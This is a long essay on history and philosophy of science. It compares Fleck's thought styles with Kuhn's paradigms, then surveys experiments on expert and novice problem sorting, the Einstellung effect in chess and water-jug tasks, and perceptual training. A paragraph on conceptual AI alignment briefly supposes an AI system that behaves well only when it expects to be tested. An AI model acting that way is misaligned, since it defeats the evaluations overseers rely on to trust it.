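# Thought Styles, Disciplinary Matrices and the Framings Researchers Absorb in Training

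## Fleck's and Kuhn's accounts of what scientific training passes on

Students of a science learn facts, theories and techniques, mostly as beliefs that they can state, question and drop if given enough reason. They also absorb a framing, which is a set of assumptions that determine what counts as a problem, a relevant fact and a possible answer before anyone proposes an answer. A framing is harder to doubt than a belief, mostly because nobody states it as a claim. The best-known accounts of how scientific communities pass on framings come from Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, and Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher. Fleck called what a community shares its thought style, while Kuhn called it a paradigm and, later, a disciplinary matrix.

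One of Fleck's medical examples shows the difference between a belief and a framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* entry recounts that nineteenth-century doctors had several definitions of syphilis. One defined it as the "carnal scourge", which included gonorrhoea and soft chancre, and another as the disease that mercury treats. If a patient with a venereal complaint takes mercury and gets worse, a doctor who holds the first definition learns that mercury sometimes fails against syphilis, while a doctor who holds the second learns that the patient has something else. They agree about everything that happened to the patient, and more trials of mercury would not settle their disagreement. "Mercury cures syphilis" is a false belief for the first doctor, but for the second it is part of the framing, so no experiment can test it.

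### Fleck: thought collectives and thought styles

Fleck (1896–1961) came to philosophy from laboratory medicine. He studied medicine in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, assisted the typhus specialist Rudolf Weigl, and in 1923 set up a private bacteriological laboratory while also working in hospital departments that diagnosed syphilis. In 1933 he sent a book manuscript to Moritz Schlick, who led the group of philosophers known as the Vienna Circle. *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache* (2018), by Engler, Renn and Schemmel, quotes the covering letter, in which Fleck complained that philosophers of knowledge mostly studied an imagined ideal of it and that their usual examples misled them. He took his own material from medicine because elementary physics was so old that one could hardly trace its origins, and everyone learned newer physics at school, already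 organised into a system.

Springer turned down Fleck's book, *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, and a Basel publisher brought it out in German in 1935. Only one of its nineteen pre-war reviews appeared in a philosophy journal. During the war the Germans deported Fleck to Auschwitz and then Buchenwald, where he belonged to a group of prisoners producing a typhus vaccine. He survived, became a professor in Lublin and emigrated to Israel in 1957. His publisher sold no copies of the book between 1962 and 1966, and pulped the remaining 258.

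Fleck defined a thought collective as a community of people who exchange ideas. It can last for one conversation or for many generations. He observed that when several people talk about something important, they start to say things that none of them would have thought of alone or said in other company. Each listener also understands an idea a little differently from how the speaker meant it, and passes on the altered version. After enough of these exchanges, the group has a thought style, which is a way of seeing and judging that no member designed, and nobody can say who introduced it or when.

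Fleck formally defines a thought style as a readiness for directed perception, a shared disposition to notice some things and pass over others. Mößner (2011), in *Thought Styles and Paradigms*, stresses that the definition also includes the problems that interest the collective, the judgements it finds evident, its methods, and sometimes its manner of writing. A thought style comes closest to a framing in its choice of problems. Fleck held that researchers' questions arise within their own style, whose methods can usually answer them, and that researchers regard other groups' questions as unimportant or senseless. The concept predates his book. *Thought Styles*, a reference entry, traces it to the sociologist Karl Mannheim, whose work Fleck apparently did not know.

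Fleck distinguished the active elements of knowledge, which a collective contributes, from the passive elements, which then follow whether its members like them or not. For example, chemists once set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16 by convention, which is an active element. The ratio between the weights of oxygen and hydrogen is passive, so hydrogen then had to be 1.008. Members experience the passive elements of their own style as objective reality and hardly notice the active ones. When they encounter a foreign style, they see only what is arbitrary in it.

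The distinction between active and passive elements blurs in harder cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unclear, and Kuhn found it unenlightening. Fleck remarked that myths contain few passive elements, whereas scientists try to add as many as they can. Still, the distinction gives a rough way to compare fields by how many of their results could have come out against their members' wishes.

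Once a style is sophisticated enough, the collective divides into an esoteric circle of specialists and an exoteric circle of the wider public that relies on them. Newcomers start in the outer circle. They first read popular science, where the specialist's "it seems that" has become "science has proven". Next they read textbooks, which already reflect choices about what the field will treat as settled. Then they run experiments under supervision and gain experience that books can't supply. Because of this order, future researchers first meet their field in its most dogmatic form, long before they read a journal article that keeps the hedges. By the end, Fleck wrote, the expert is "a specially molded individual" who cannot escape the tradition and would not be an expert otherwise.

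Fleck added that the individual is "never, or hardly ever, conscious" of the prevailing thought style. This is his boldest claim, and he had rather little to support it beyond his own years in laboratories and some episodes from the history of medicine, above all the development of the Wassermann test, a blood test for syphilis. Eva Hedfors questions his competence as a historian of medicine. She suspects that the 1920s debates over quantum physics inspired the theory, and that he then found medical episodes to illustrate it.

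Some of Fleck's other remarks leave more room for awareness than the slogan does. Mößner points out that Fleck allowed for people who belong to two closely related collectives and cannot keep the two styles apart. Fleck thought such a person either stops producing anything or creates a new style on the border between the fields, and in both cases the person has felt the conflict between the styles.

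### Kuhn: from paradigm to disciplinary matrix

Kuhn (1922–1996) was working on a doctorate in physics at Harvard when its president, James Conant, recruited him to help teach science to humanities students. In the summer of 1947, while preparing lectures on the origins of mechanics, he read Aristotle's *Physics* and found what looked like elementary blunders. In his later accounts, which Jarnicki and Greif (2022) collect in *The ‘Aristotle Experience’ Revisited*, he then realised that Aristotle used "motion" for change in general, so the reddening of the setting sun counted as motion just as its descent did. The text made sense when he read it that way. Kuhn finished the doctorate and moved into the history of science.

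Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, traces his idea of paradigms to a year he spent among social scientists, who disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists seldom did, yet Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers to such questions. He attributed the difference to paradigms, which he defined as universally recognised achievements that for a time supply a community with model problems and solutions.

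In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi quotes a late interview in which Kuhn explained why he had needed the idea of a paradigm. While drafting his chapter on ordinary research, he had assumed that scientists in a field must agree on its axioms and definitions, but as a historian he knew that they did not. They shared a set of solved problems instead. If Kuhn is right, asking scientists to list their beliefs will miss much of what holds their field together.

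Once a field has a paradigm, its scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to puzzle-solving. Like people doing a crossword, they expect their problems to have solutions, and expect that finding them depends mainly on their own ability. They ignore or explain away results that do not fit, which Kuhn called anomalies, until enough troublesome ones accumulate to shake their confidence. A crisis follows, and sometimes a revolution, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one. A field that has not yet found its first paradigm is preparadigmatic, and its rival schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry, normal science makes progress only if its practitioners are strongly committed to their shared theories, values and instruments, so a good part of scientific training goes into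 instilling that commitment.

In 1959 Kuhn spoke at a conference on scientific creativity where the other participants, mostly psychologists, praised imagination and open-mindedness. He told them that creative science depends on a rigid education, built on repeated exercises with solved problems. Looking at the history of science, it seemed to him that work inside a deeply ingrained tradition produced more tradition-breaking discoveries than work without one. Fleck held that an investigator with no bias or tradition at all would be "blind and thoughtless". On Fleck's view, then, it is impossible to teach a science without a framing, and Kuhn's view implies that trying to do so would produce less productive scientists.

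Readers objected that "paradigm" meant too many things. Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one uses in the book. Kuhn put the count at twenty-two or more in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, and sorted the uses into two groups. He proposed the name "disciplinary matrix" for everything that the members of a scientific specialty share, and "exemplar" for a concrete solved problem from which students learn to recognise and solve others. Exemplars are one part of the matrix, and he thought they were the part philosophers most needed to examine.

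| Part of the disciplinary matrix | What it is | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic generalisations | Formulas or verbal laws that members use without question | f = ma |
| Models | Preferred analogies or, when members hold them deeply, beliefs about what exists | A gas behaves like microscopic billiard balls in random motion |
| Values | Standards for judging theories and results | Accuracy |
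| Exemplars | Solved problems that the group accepts as models | The simple pendulum, worked as a case of f = ma |

Kuhn never claimed that the list was complete. He included values in a 1969 postscript but later left them out. Mößner suggests he did so because very different communities share the same values, so values do little to distinguish one community from another.

Even a formula can carry a framing, as Kuhn showed with Ohm's law, which sets current equal to voltage divided by resistance. Suppose one physicist defines resistance as voltage divided by current, which makes the law true by definition. If the ratio drifts at very high voltages, she concludes that resistance changes with voltage. A colleague who measures resistance separately, using an instrument called a Wheatstone bridge, concludes from the same drift that Ohm's law fails at high voltage. They would plan different follow-up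 experiments. Until somebody tried the high voltages, their results would not have revealed that they understood the law differently.

Kindi thinks Kuhn conceded too much by splitting "paradigm" into a narrow and a wide sense. On her reading, scientists build a tradition by working from exemplars, so the two senses belong together. Kuhn later abandoned "disciplinary matrix" and wrote about lexicons and taxonomies, which moved his theory away from what scientists do and towards the language they use.

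### What Kuhn took from Fleck, and where they differ

Kuhn read Fleck's book in 1949 or soon after, after seeing it cited in a footnote. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he mentioned it once, in the preface, as an essay that "anticipates many of my own ideas". When people later asked what he had taken from it, he said he was almost totally uncertain. He granted that it had reassured him and had probably helped him see that his problem had a sociological side. He also complained about Fleck's German and disliked the term "thought collective" because it seemed to him to treat a group as one large mind.

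Jarnicki and Greif consider the likeness between the theories too great for coincidence. They found that Kuhn first called his reading of Aristotle a revelation in 1976, in the foreword he was writing for the English translation of Fleck; until then he had spoken of shock and surprise. K. Brad Wray, a Kuhn scholar they quote, holds that more careful studies show the similarities are superficial. Jarnicki and Greif admit they have no conclusive proof of borrowing. But Kuhn had known Fleck's book for more than a decade when he published his own, so the agreement between their theories should not count as two independent findings.

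Mößner argues that Fleck's "thought style" and Kuhn's "paradigm" are not equivalent, and Sauerland, in *Der Begriff des Denkstils bei Ludwik Fleck*, likewise finds that they match only to a very limited extent. But Mößner sees a large overlap in what they say about education. Both men describe training as closer to indoctrination than to reflective persuasion, and both say its effects are largely involuntary. She also finds a counterpart to Kuhn's exemplars in Fleck's work, though Fleck had no name for it.

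The theories differ in scope. Kuhn wrote about mature sciences, drew most of his examples from physics and chemistry, and was reluctant to extend his theory to politics or culture. Fleck found thought styles in commerce, sport, fashion and religion, and believed that two people in conversation were enough to start one. He also paid attention to people who belong to several collectives, such as a scientist who is also a churchgoer and a party member, because they carry ideas from one to another. Kuhn considered overlapping membership only within a science, as with a physicist who is also a radio astronomer.

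Fleck and Kuhn also disagree about change. For Fleck, a thought style shifts a little with every exchange of ideas, and old ideas persist in altered form inside new ones. For Kuhn, long stretches of steady work end in breaks, after which scientists have trouble even translating the older theory, a problem he called incommensurability. Fleck also described periods of "intellectual unrest" in which researchers see the old picture and the new one by turns, which makes the contrast less stark. Still, the two accounts differ on what a student inherits. Kuhn's student, if trained in a quiet period, receives a fixed set of commitments that only a crisis will open to question, whereas Fleck thought every generation receives a slightly different style and assumes it was always that way. Mößner notes that because Fleck stresses continuity, he gives no clear answer about when a new thought style begins.

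Fleck put feeling at the centre of his account, while Kuhn mostly left it out and concentrated on formulas and solved puzzles. According to Fleck, every thought collective has a mood. In natural science it consists of reverence for objective truth, a belief that truth lies in some distant future, and a good deal of hero worship. This mood also produces solidarity among members and disdain for outsiders. Someone who wanted to find out what a training had passed on would start with the problem sets if they followed Kuhn, but Fleck's account would also lead them to ask whom the students admired and what made them laugh.

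### Alignment research and its conceptual branch

The difference in scope matters for a field as young as AI alignment. Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and to find ways to check whether they do. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train models, test them for deception, and examine their internal computations. Conceptual alignment research asks what alignment is and how anyone could achieve it, mainly through argument and mathematics. Its questions include what it means for a system to have a goal, and whether a system far more capable than its overseers would let them correct it. Experiments correct this work only weakly, partly because many of the questions concern systems more capable than any that researchers can yet test. A system that behaved well only when it expected a test would also pass, so passing doesn't settle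 whether it would behave well otherwise. Researchers who disagree about what "goal" means can also interpret the same experiment in opposite ways, much like the two doctors with their mercury. Mathematics is of limited help because a computer can check every line of a proof but not whether the definitions capture what people were worried about. The branch has few passive elements in Fleck's sense, and it looks preparadigmatic in Kuhn's because it has no solved problem that all its practitioners accept as a model.

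## How solved problems teach students what counts as similar

Kuhn's interest in whether members of a field share solved problems goes back to a complaint physics students often make, that they have read a chapter of the textbook and understood all of it but still cannot do the exercises at the end. Kuhn thought, from experience, that the difficulty nearly always lies in setting up the equations, and that students nearly always overcome it by seeing the new problem as like one they have already met. After that, they can go wrong only in the algebra. If he was right, the exercises teach students to see similarities between problems, which they do not learn from reading the chapter.

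### From one formula to many equations

In pure mathematics, a formula enters every proof in the same form, or in one that follows from it by substitution. Physicists hardly ever use f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, in that form. For a body in free fall they write

mg = m d²s/dt²

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen, and d²s/dt² the acceleration. For a simple pendulum they write

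mg sin θ = −m d²s/dt²

where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, and s is now the distance along the arc. Two weights joined by springs need two equations, because the force on each depends on where the other is. Kuhn called f = ma a generalisation-sketch for this reason.

A student can't get the pendulum equation from f = ma by algebra alone. She has to decide that only the part of the weight along the arc moves the bob, that she can ignore the string's pull because it acts at right angles to the motion, and that the force needs a minus sign because it drives the bob back towards the middle.

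Kuhn pointed out that even if f = ma were shorthand for a long list of particular equations, and students memorised the list, they would still need a way to tell which equation goes with which problem. He also observed that physicists facing a problem none of them has seen before can often agree on which equation applies before anyone runs an experiment, and they are right remarkably often.

His historical example is a chain of three solutions. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, however steep, and he learned to see the ball as like a pendulum whose bob is a single point. Christiaan Huygens then studied real pendulums, whose weight is spread along their length. He imagined the swinging body as many of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, then released from one another in mid-swing. Each point would rise to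 its own height, but their shared centre of gravity would rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's pendulum to find how fast water leaves a hole in a tank. In modern symbols, suppose that in a brief instant a small fraction ε of the water escapes through a hole at depth h. This is equivalent to moving that fraction from the surface down to the hole, so the centre of gravity of all the water drops by εh. Suppose, as Huygens did for the pendulum, that every particle then flies upwards separately. The escaping water, moving at speed v, would climb to a height of v²/2g, while the rest of the water in a wide tank is hardly moving, so the centre of gravity would rise by εv²/2g. Setting the rise equal to the drop gives v = √(2gh). According to Kuhn, Bernoulli found this result without Newton's laws. He needed to see a leaking tank as a kind of pendulum,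 which few people would do unless they had followed the earlier steps.

Philosophers of science explained differently how scientists connect formulas with the world. They appealed to correspondence rules, which tie each term to a measurement or to a set of conditions for using it. Kuhn found very few such rules in textbooks. When philosophers asked scientists for them, the scientists tended to call the rules irrelevant and then to "grow uncommonly inarticulate". The rules they did produce varied from one scientist to the next.

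A philosopher could still study everything a community has done and write rules that fit all of it, but several sets of rules would fit. Kuhn's example was Ohm's law. Suppose the physicist who defines resistance as voltage divided by current and her colleague who measures it with a Wheatstone bridge have always got 10 ohms for a certain coil (the figures are made up). At a voltage nobody has tried before, the ratio of voltage to current comes out at 12. She records a resistance of 12 ohms and asks what high voltage does to the coil. He keeps the bridge's value of 10, records a smaller current than Ohm's law predicts, and asks what is wrong with the law. Either rule would fit all the community's past work, so a philosopher who had chosen one of them might have been wrong about how the community would interpret this new result.

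### Swans, geese and ducks

Kuhn illustrated how someone could learn a similarity without a rule by describing a boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. Johnny can already recognise birds and pick out robins, but he can't yet identify waterfowl. His father points out a swan. Johnny soon calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him that it is a goose. Johnny identifies the next swan correctly but then calls a duck a goose. After a few more corrections, he can name the birds as well as his father does, without his father needing to define them.

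By then Johnny expects geese to hiss and bite, and he expects water wherever he sees a swan. He has also learned that swans, geese and ducks are separate families with nothing in between. His father never said so, but taught it through the way he sorted the birds, and Kuhn stressed that Johnny did not discover the three families for himself. This is probably the clearest example in Kuhn's work of how a teacher can pass on a framing without stating it, because the pupil absorbs a claim about what exists while he thinks he is only learning names.

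Suppose someone replaces Johnny's skill with written rules. On a chart where similar birds sit close together, a rule for "swan" amounts to a line around the swans. If the line runs tightly around the swans Johnny has seen, the next one may fall outside it, although anyone can see that it is a swan. If the lines are drawn wide enough to fill the chart, every possible bird gets a name, but Johnny loses the information that no bird falls between swans and geese. A line between these extremes works until an unusual swan turns up and someone has to redraw it. Kuhn concluded that Johnny would gain nothing from the rules and would lose something. But he allowed that Johnny would need a definition if he met a series of birds that filled the gap between swans and geese, and that "all swans are white" would save him time if he had independent reasons to trust colour.

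The argument works well against fixed boundaries but less well against rules in general, because "Give each bird the name of the known bird it most resembles" is also a rule, and it covers all of these cases. Kuhn would presumably have answered that this rule only describes what Johnny already does. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can say what "most resembles" means.

### A small numerical illustration

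Kuhn was in the early stages of modelling this on a computer. His program was meant to represent each object as a point in a space, with the distance between two points showing how different the objects were. Once he had specified which objects belonged together, the program could calculate where to place them. A much simpler version, with invented problems and numbers, shows what training might change.

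A block slides from rest down a frictionless slope of height h, and the student has to find its speed at the bottom. Call this problem Slide. She has solved two problems before. In Rest, a block sits still on a rough slope and she had to find the friction that holds it there. In Drop, a stone falls from height h and she had to find its speed on landing. Score each problem on two features: whether it contains a slope (1 for yes, 0 for no), and whether the natural solution compares energy at the start and the end (1) or balances forces (0). Slide is then (1, 1), Rest is (1, 0) and Drop is (0, 1). The distance between two problems x and y is

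d = √(Σ w(x − y)²)

where the sum runs over the features and w is the weight that the student gives to each.

| Student | Weight on slope | Weight on energy | Distance from Slide to Rest | Distance from Slide to Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert | 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert who ignores slopes | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The novice and the expert both read the same words correctly, but they differ in which solved problem they judge most similar. The novice picks Rest and starts drawing force diagrams, which can work but takes longer. The expert picks Drop and writes down √(2gh) almost at once.

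For the expert in the last row, Slide and Drop have become the same problem. This does no harm when the question is about speed, because the answer is the same for both. But on a slope of 30 degrees the block takes twice as long as the stone, and an expert who gives slopes no weight has nothing to remind her that the times might differ. She never decided that slopes don't matter, but if every exercise she solved was about speed, a weight of zero fitted all of them.

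The illustration is oversimplified because both students start with the same two features. A real novice may have no notion of comparing energy at two moments, so she would lack that feature altogether.

The distance formula also raises an objection to Kuhn. It is a rule, so perhaps Johnny and the physicists follow rules after all. Kuhn addressed this point in his 1969 postscript, which Savojardo (2023) quotes at length in *Similarity Judgments and Exemplars*. He granted that a mechanism in the brain might fully explain how people recognise similar cases, but denied that this explanation would answer the question "Similar with respect to what?", which he took to be a request for criteria. Savojardo finds it puzzling that Kuhn called the perception of similarity both learned and primitive, and looks for a solution in theories that ground thought in the body. It may be enough to say that the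 ability is learned because training sets the weights, and primitive because people do not infer similarity from anything more basic that they could state. With two features, anyone could state the weights in a sentence. Kuhn's claim becomes interesting when many features interact, but he did not measure how often that happens in science.

### How novices and experts sort physics problems

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, compared eight advanced doctoral students in physics with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into piles by how they would solve them, and did so without pencil or paper. The experts made 8.4 piles on average and the novices 8.6. When asked to sort the problems again, both groups closely reproduced their first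 piles, so the novices were not guessing.

The novices and experts sorted the problems into very different piles. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight experts grouped two problems that are solved by conservation of energy, and six grouped two that call for Newton's second law, although the problems in each pair did not look alike. The participants used twenty distinct categories, and the two groups shared only five of them.

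For a second test, Chi and colleagues put together twenty problems in which the objects and the physical laws varied separately, so that a spring might appear in a force problem or an energy problem. They reported how four people sorted them. A novice sorted by objects, with one pile for "always a block of some mass hanging down". He also filed two problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy, although the main principle was conservation of momentum. A fourth-year undergraduate recognised force problems as such, but made separate piles for those with springs, pulleys and slopes. A graduate student and a physics professor both sorted by physical law, with the student departing from the researchers' own classification on four problems and the professor on one. The weight people give to physical laws over objects seems to grow gradually with training, though with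 one person at each stage this is only suggestive.

Experts and novices seem to start from much the same words. When Chi and colleagues asked eight experts and eight novices to circle the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the experts' choices were almost always a subset of the novices'. In interviews, two novices said they had relied on things like friction and gravity, while two physicists mentioned features they had inferred from the text but that it didn't state, such as a "before and after situation".

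This is good evidence that people with more training differ from those with less in which problems they find similar. It gives less support to Kuhn's further claim that they cannot say what makes the problems similar. The experts labelled their piles with the names of physical laws, so they could say what the problems had in common. Chi and colleagues also proposed that a set of rules linking features to categories could do the sorting, which is close to the account Kuhn was arguing against.

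The experts also took longer on the first sort, at 45 seconds a problem against the novices' 30, so they were not simply recognising problems at a glance. In the interviews, however, one physicist first proposed a principle after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. The researchers compared different people instead of following the same students over time, so they could not tell whether the exercises had changed the experts or whether people who already thought that way had stayed in physics.

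Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, describes many follow-up studies, one of which makes the contrast between experts and novices less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mostly on underlying principles when they judged whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface resemblance clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mostly on surface features but were capable of using principles. In terms of the illustration, physics training reduces some weights without bringing them to zero. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a sorting task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They treat sorting by principle as only one of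 several indirect signs of expertise.

The physics problems in these experiments also have known answers. Everyone, including the novices, would accept that the professor's piles are better, because they lead to solutions that work. When two research groups sort the open problems of their field differently, there is no accepted expert to settle the disagreement, and each group may think the other is sorting by superficial features, as novices do.

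### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The expert who gave slopes no weight had stopped noticing a difference that mattered. Psychologists have studied something similar in the laboratory, which they call the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) give one of his problems, which is to measure out exactly 100 units using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

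Luchins first gave people five problems that could all be solved by the same long method. The next two problems could also be solved by a shortcut. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling the first jug and pouring off 3. Over 80 per cent of participants missed the shortcut, according to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). The following problem could be solved only by the short method, and 64 per cent failed it, compared with 5 per cent of a group that had skipped the five introductory problems. Those five problems worked as exemplars, and they were enough to make most participants fail an easy problem.

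People who have practised jug problems for five minutes are not experts, so Bilalić and colleagues studied chess players. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest. One took five moves and used the smothered mate, a famous pattern that young players learn early. The other took three moves and was less familiar. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but still allowed the three-move solution. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

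| Players | Found the three-move mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (weaker) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | Not tested | 0% |

Every strong player who had missed the three-move mate found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so they had not lacked the knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, a gap at which the weaker player practically never wins. Twelve experts who saw both solutions underestimated the effect, predicting that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter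 one.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe a follow-up that tracked the eye movements of candidate masters. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then believed they were searching for a shorter solution, but they went on looking mainly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They sincerely but wrongly reported an open-minded search. This is a small-scale version of Fleck's claim that people hardly ever notice their own thought style, and the study measured the effect, which Fleck's historical episodes could not do.

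The effect has limits, however. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eyes and confirmed that the familiar solution biases attention. But when they made the familiar move a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and gradually stopped looking at it. The smothered mate was such an effective trap because it did win the game. By analogy, a research framing should be hardest to notice where it produces respectable results, or where researchers can't quickly find out that a result is bad.

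All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, typically within seven seconds of starting to look for it, so the strongest players didn't fit the picture of the rigid expert either. This fits poorly with a remark in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, quoted by Bilalić and colleagues, that the people who make fundamental inventions are almost always very young or new to the field. At least in chess, more training helped, possibly because grandmasters have learned a huge number of patterns, including unfashionable ones, whereas Kuhn's physics students all solve nearly the same exercises. If so, the variety of a student's exemplars matters more than their number, but these experiments didn't vary the two separately.

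The chess players also agreed that they were looking for the shortest win, and they recognised it when they saw it. Scientists with different framings may disagree about what would count as success. An older experiment on the card game bridge comes closer to that situation. The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules and found that experts had more trouble than novices in adapting to deep changes, although they still played better overall. Bilalić and colleagues discount the result because bridge with new rules is a different game, in which nobody is yet an expert. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as research on expertise, but the change of game may make it more relevant to Kuhn, who thought that a scientific revolution changes a field in a similar way.

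### What cognitive science adds to Kuhn's account

Philosophers who think that psychology vindicates Kuhn have defended this view in two ways. In *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, the philosopher of science Bird (2012) starts from exemplars, the solved problems that students learn from. He argues that working through them produces habits of thought, much as practising scales makes a pianist's fingering automatic. A trained physicist moves straight from "this thing swings" to a certain equation, and an Aristotelian moved straight from "this thing is moving" to "something is keeping it in motion". Such steps feel obvious to people who have these habits but look like gaps in the argument to outsiders.

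Bird's evidence includes the sorting experiment by Chi and colleagues, studies of scientists who reason by analogy, and the success of computer programs that store old cases and solve a new one by adapting the closest match. He concedes that the programs are only indirect evidence, because they show that the method can work but not that people use it. He also reports a useful criticism by another philosopher, Thomas Nickles, that Kuhn's exemplars are all successes, whereas the programs typically store failures too. A student who has only seen an analogy work has not learned where it fails. In the earlier illustration, one exercise about the time a block takes to slide down would have been enough to restore the weight on slopes.

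Bird compares the physicist's sense of similarity to an art expert's ability to recognise a painter's style. The comparison also shows that such a sense can be wrong. The art historian Max Friedländer claimed he could attribute a picture after a glance, but only about half of his attributions are still accepted.

The other approach starts from concepts. Andersen, Barker and Chen (1996), in *Kuhn's mature philosophy of science and cognitive psychology*, draw on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who showed in the 1970s that people reliably grade some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a sparrow over a chicken as an example of a bird. If people sorted birds by a definition, the argument goes, everything that met it would be equally a bird, so they must be using something more like Johnny's sense of resemblance. To describe that sense more exactly, Andersen and colleagues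 use the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's idea of a frame, which lists a concept's attributes, such as neck length and body size, the values each can take, and the links between them. Two people can use different parts of a frame and still sort birds the same way. A child may tell ducks from geese by colour and beak shape while his teacher uses beak shape and neck length. As with Ohm's law, the fact that they have agreed on every bird so far does not mean they rely on the same features.

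Rosch's results are robust, but they prove less than Andersen and colleagues want. "Even number" has an exact definition, yet most people still find 4 a better example than 106, so a graded sense of what is typical can exist alongside a strict rule. Bird suggests that typical examples may only be a shortcut for applying concepts quickly. He also doubts that "Second Thoughts on Paradigms" contains a theory of concepts at all. He seems right about this, since its waterfowl example is meant to explain how students group problems.

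Bird's main complaint is that much scientific change involves no new concepts. Doctors long believed that excess acid, brought on by things like stress, caused most stomach ulcers. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, doctors already had the concepts of an ulcer and a bacterial infection, yet Marshall's wife overheard specialists at a conference calling his work rubbish. Bird attributes this largely to habits doctors had formed over decades of working with the stress theory, though he admits that his proposals need more empirical confirmation. A simpler cause was that many physicians believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. This was an ordinary belief that they could state and bacteriologists could correct, and nobody has measured how much of the resistance came from it and how much from habit.

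## How training changes what an observer notices

In Kuhn's account, physics students learn to see which problems are alike. Fleck thought that scientists also have to learn to see in a more literal sense, and that as they learn, they stop noticing other things.

### Learning to see

Fleck began *Scientific observation and perception in general* (1935) by saying that, until quite recently, scientists had thought they first recorded what was in front of them and drew their conclusions afterwards. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had expressed this view by saying that a researcher with infinite time would need only one instruction, to look and to look well.

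Fleck replied with the case of a layperson in a laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that when scientists ask her to describe an experiment, she gives a long description full of accidental details and leaves out what they would consider important. She might mention the label on a bottle but not that the liquid in one tube stayed cloudy. Her eyesight is fine and she is trying hard, but she could report endless differences and can't know which ones matter.

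Hagner (2012), in *Perception, knowledge and freedom in the age of extremes*, explains that Fleck distinguished two kinds of observation. The first is vague initial looking, which has no direction and leaves every possibility open. The second is the direct perception of form, which requires experience in the field and lets an observer see a whole at once. Fleck demonstrated the change from the first to the second with a photograph in *To look, to see, to know* (1947). He asked whether it showed the skin of a toad, a mould, or the neck of an old mountaineer, before revealing that it was a cloud. Once viewers know this and look at the unchanged photograph again from further away, they immediately see a deep sky with a large fluffy cloud.

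Medical students go through this change over several years. Their teachers show them many cases of a disease, along with cases of other diseases, and tell them how it usually develops. The students learn by example, as Johnny did with the swans and geese. A student who has completed this training sees the disease directly but cannot explain how, just as most readers cannot explain how they recognise the letter A in an unfamiliar typeface.

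According to Fleck, a developed thought style enables people to see many forms but makes it impossible for them to see others. They also forget that there was ever anything to be confused about. Specialists who turn to a new kind of phenomenon are laypeople again, so their first reports are full of comparisons with familiar things and warnings that the comparisons sometimes fail. Later papers drop the comparisons and state what the researchers observed.

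Fleck therefore claimed both that training lets people see things they would otherwise miss and that it makes them miss things they would otherwise see. These claims need separate evidence. His idea of form came from Gestalt psychology, whose proponents held that people perceive wholes instead of assembling them from separate sensations, but Hagner notes that Fleck used the idea without citing particular research. Later psychologists did experiments that bear on both claims.

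### Playing cards and lung scans

In 1949, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published the experiment that Kuhn later used in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. They showed playing cards to 28 students, briefly at first and then for longer, until the students named each card correctly. Some of the cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. They identified all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but still failed on about a tenth of the trick cards after a full second.

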